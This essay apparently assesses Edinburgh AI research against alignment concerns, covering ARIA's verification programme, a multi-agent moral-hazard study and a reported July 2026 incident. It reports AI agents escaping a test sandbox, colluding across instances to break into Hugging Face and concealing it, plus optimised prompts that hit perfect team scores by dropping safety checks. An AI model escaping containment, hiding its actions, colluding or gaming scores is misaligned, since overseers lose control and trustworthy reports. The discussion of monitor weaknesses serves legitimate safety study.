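The world model is the most likely of these to be wrong. ARIA wanted models that "soundly over approximate" the real situation, meaning they must include every event that can happen but may also include some that can't. If people in the warehouse walk at up to two metres per second, a model that allows for three is safe but may make the robot slower than necessary. A model that allows for only one could lead to certifying a robot that runs into people. Writing a sound model of a warehouse seems possible, but it would be far harder for a hospital or the internet.

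ARIA expected the theory work to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of these languages. It lists Kammar's project and several others as closed, which may mean only that the work finished on schedule. The list doesn't show what his team produced, and a finished definition isn't easy to find.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has since become more practical. It is now putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware. Some deal with containing AI agents, and others with ordinary security, such as protecting the code on Android devices.

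### The AI Security Institute's grant for agents in games

Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen won a grant for "Understanding and Improving the Behaviour of AI Agents in Competitive and Cooperative Games". It was one of 20 projects chosen from more than 300 applications, and each project received up to £200,000 for about a year. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, this area of work aims to find out how AI agents might come to compete or collude without their designers intending it.

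That comes closer than anything in the table to considering systems whose goals differ from their users'. But the grant came from a programme on systemic safety, which is about protecting infrastructure and society from AI failures, and alignment is only part of that. Two other awards in the same round list the University of Edinburgh, one for AI investment guidance and one, shared with Glasgow, for wearable devices.

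No paper credited to the games project is easy to find, so its contribution is still unclear. Other researchers' work gives an idea of what such a project could discover. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which each agent must choose an option, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, and it has to give up its own work and pay a fee to do so. With two agents, finding out changes the payoff of the agent that does it by

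$$m=\alpha-0.35-k$$

Here $\alpha$ is that agent's share of the team reward, 0.35 is what its own work would have earned, and $k$ is the fee. If the fee is 0.10, an agent that maximizes only its own payoff will check for danger only if it gets more than 45% of the team reward, even when checking would benefit the team as a whole.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed this selfish rule closely, switching within 0.013 of the predicted share on average. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where it would lose by checking, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. All three models understood the payoffs perfectly, so misunderstanding them doesn't explain the difference.

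In another part of the study, Malenfant let a program rewrite the agents' instructions to raise their score. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The agents had stopped warning each other because the new instructions exploited a pattern in which the most attractive option was always unsafe. When Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero.

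This is a serious warning for research on teams of agents, including Edinburgh's, which mostly judges methods by the team's score. Here, a perfect score hid the complete loss of the safety check. Edinburgh's researchers often test under altered conditions and with unfamiliar partners, which is part of the remedy, since an altered condition exposed this problem.

Intentions are also hard to establish in such games. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by defining collusion in terms of the resulting payoffs, whatever the agents intended. Goal recognition instead tries to infer the intention.

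### Funding and people

Funders have recently moved towards the School's strengths. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks for incentives that direct strategic AI agents to good equilibria, in terms close to those of Edinburgh's work on stochastic games. Google DeepMind's *Scaling AI Safety Research for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) announced a funding call of up to $10 million with several partners, including ARIA and Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences praises work on stylised games but wants tests with longer runs and realistic tools, memory and budgets for the agents, none of which level-based foraging offers.

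An award from the Alignment Project would be the clearest sign that an alignment funder recognises Edinburgh's work. The project received more than 800 applications and chose 60, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The announcement describes three of the winners, none of them led from Edinburgh. The full list wasn't available, so the other 57 may include Edinburgh projects. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, publicised its researchers' awards. A similar notice from Edinburgh is not easy to find, which is weak evidence that it won none. The Institute had promised a second round for summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely this year.

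Some researchers have moved closer to alignment. Aryo Gema, who led the work on errors in MMLU, studied inverse scaling during his Anthropic fellowship. Fazl Barez, who co-wrote the Python swap paper, later led *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Miceli-Barone and Cohen, two of his co-authors on the Python paper, went on to the games project. These few careers don't establish a general shift toward alignment at the School.

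### *AI Safety for Everyone*

Bálint Gyevnár, who developed CEMA, wrote *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon. They object to treating AI safety mainly as an effort to prevent human extinction. They argue that this framing may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction risk against safety measures in general.

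To find out what safety researchers actually work on, they reviewed the literature:

1. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases of academic papers for AI terms together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". After refining the search and removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers.
2. They followed citations from 11 influential papers, which added 117.
3. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't state a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383 of the 2,783.
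4. They read these, labelled them with keywords and sorted them into eight types of risk.

In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images. The smallest dealt with what they call undesirable behaviour, including agents that tamper with their own rewards, rewrite their own code or resist correction, and this group also included papers on extinction. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering long practised in fields like aviation.

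The review shows that a lot of safety research has nothing to do with extinction. Its ranking of risks is less reliable, because a search for "robust" will find many papers about noise. The third step should have removed papers with no interest in safety, but some may have passed because they mention it in their introductions. The review also covers mostly peer-reviewed papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it leaves out much of the work AI companies publish themselves and the online forums where many alignment researchers discuss their ideas. These omissions probably make alignment research look smaller than it is.

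A critic can accept the whole review and still worry that the field's breadth obscures how little work addresses the hardest problem. Counting papers shows where researchers spend their time, not which risks matter most. If a hundred papers make image classifiers more robust and one deals with systems that resist correction, the field is broad but has hardly started on the second problem. A university or government could fund a great deal of "AI safety" without funding any work on that problem.

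Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they don't want to diminish work on existential risk. Kasirzadeh's later article in Tech Policy Press, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, calls for an agenda that keeps "low-probability catastrophes on the radar" while prioritizing measurable risks. Many alignment researchers would dispute that the probability is low, and counting papers can't settle that disagreement.

Nearly all of the School's work on trust counts as safety research by the review's broad standard, and most of it can be justified without reference to alignment. A chatbot that gives a bank customer the wrong age limit, for example, is already a problem. But because the standard is so broad, the label "safety" doesn't show whether anyone is working on systems that act against their operators' wishes.

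### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK Parliament, describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

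Ad hoc teamwork is the Edinburgh subject that most resembles the July attack, but it usually has the opposite aim. Its methods help agents cooperate with whoever they meet, whereas the operators of the agents in the attack didn't want them to cooperate at all. An agent trained with a wide range of partners might have joined the group more easily. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from collusion, where agents cooperate although people don't want them to. Edinburgh's teamwork research is mostly about miscoordination, while the July attack was closer to collusion.

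The prediction methods inside that research could be more useful than the teamwork itself. About 500 agents didn't join, and a model that predicted which agents were about to join would have given the operators some warning. OpenAI ran all the agents, so it would have had the records LIAM needs for training. But LIAM's tests used fixed policies, while these agents exchanged messages that could change what the others did. GPL handles changing teams, but its tests had at most five agents, which form 10 pairs, compared with 719,400 pairs for 1,200 agents.

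Goal recognition could have identified the agents' goal only if that goal was among the candidates it was given. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A designer might well have listed only "do the task" and "steal the answers". Inverse planning would then have divided all the probability between two wrong goals, unless the system could report that neither fitted.

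Reading the agents' messages and reasoning is more direct and doesn't require a list of goals, but the volume of messages makes it difficult. A monitor that flagged 1% of 70,000 harmless messages would raise 700 false alarms. It would also have to recognise a plan spread over many agents' messages, each of which might look innocent. Edinburgh's tests of explanations examine one model's reasons for one decision at a time.

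The methods for estimating rare failures assume that failures are independent, which was far from true here. Innes and Ramamoorthy's crash estimate treated detection errors as independent of each other within a given situation. If tests of a single agent had shown a 10% chance that it would join an attack, and the agents had acted independently, about 120 of the 1,200 would have joined, and the chance of 700 joining would have been practically zero. Agents that talk to each other don't act independently, and agents with the same weights may not either, even if they never talk. Hammond and colleagues criticise developers for testing AI systems in isolation when the systems will soon interact. They also warn that a group may develop goals or abilities that none of its members has alone, so aligning each agent separately may not be enough.

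Safety requirements carry over best, because they apply to actions whatever the reason for them. "Never contact a computer outside the test" is a perfectly good rule in temporal logic:

$$\Box\,\neg\,(\text{outside contact})$$

A program can check for violations of this rule without modelling 1,200 agents, inferring their goals or relying on their explanations. Proving that the agents can't break the rule is harder, because the proof needs a model of the test environment that includes every way out. If engineers had assumed the environment was isolated, they could have produced a valid proof and the agents would still have escaped.
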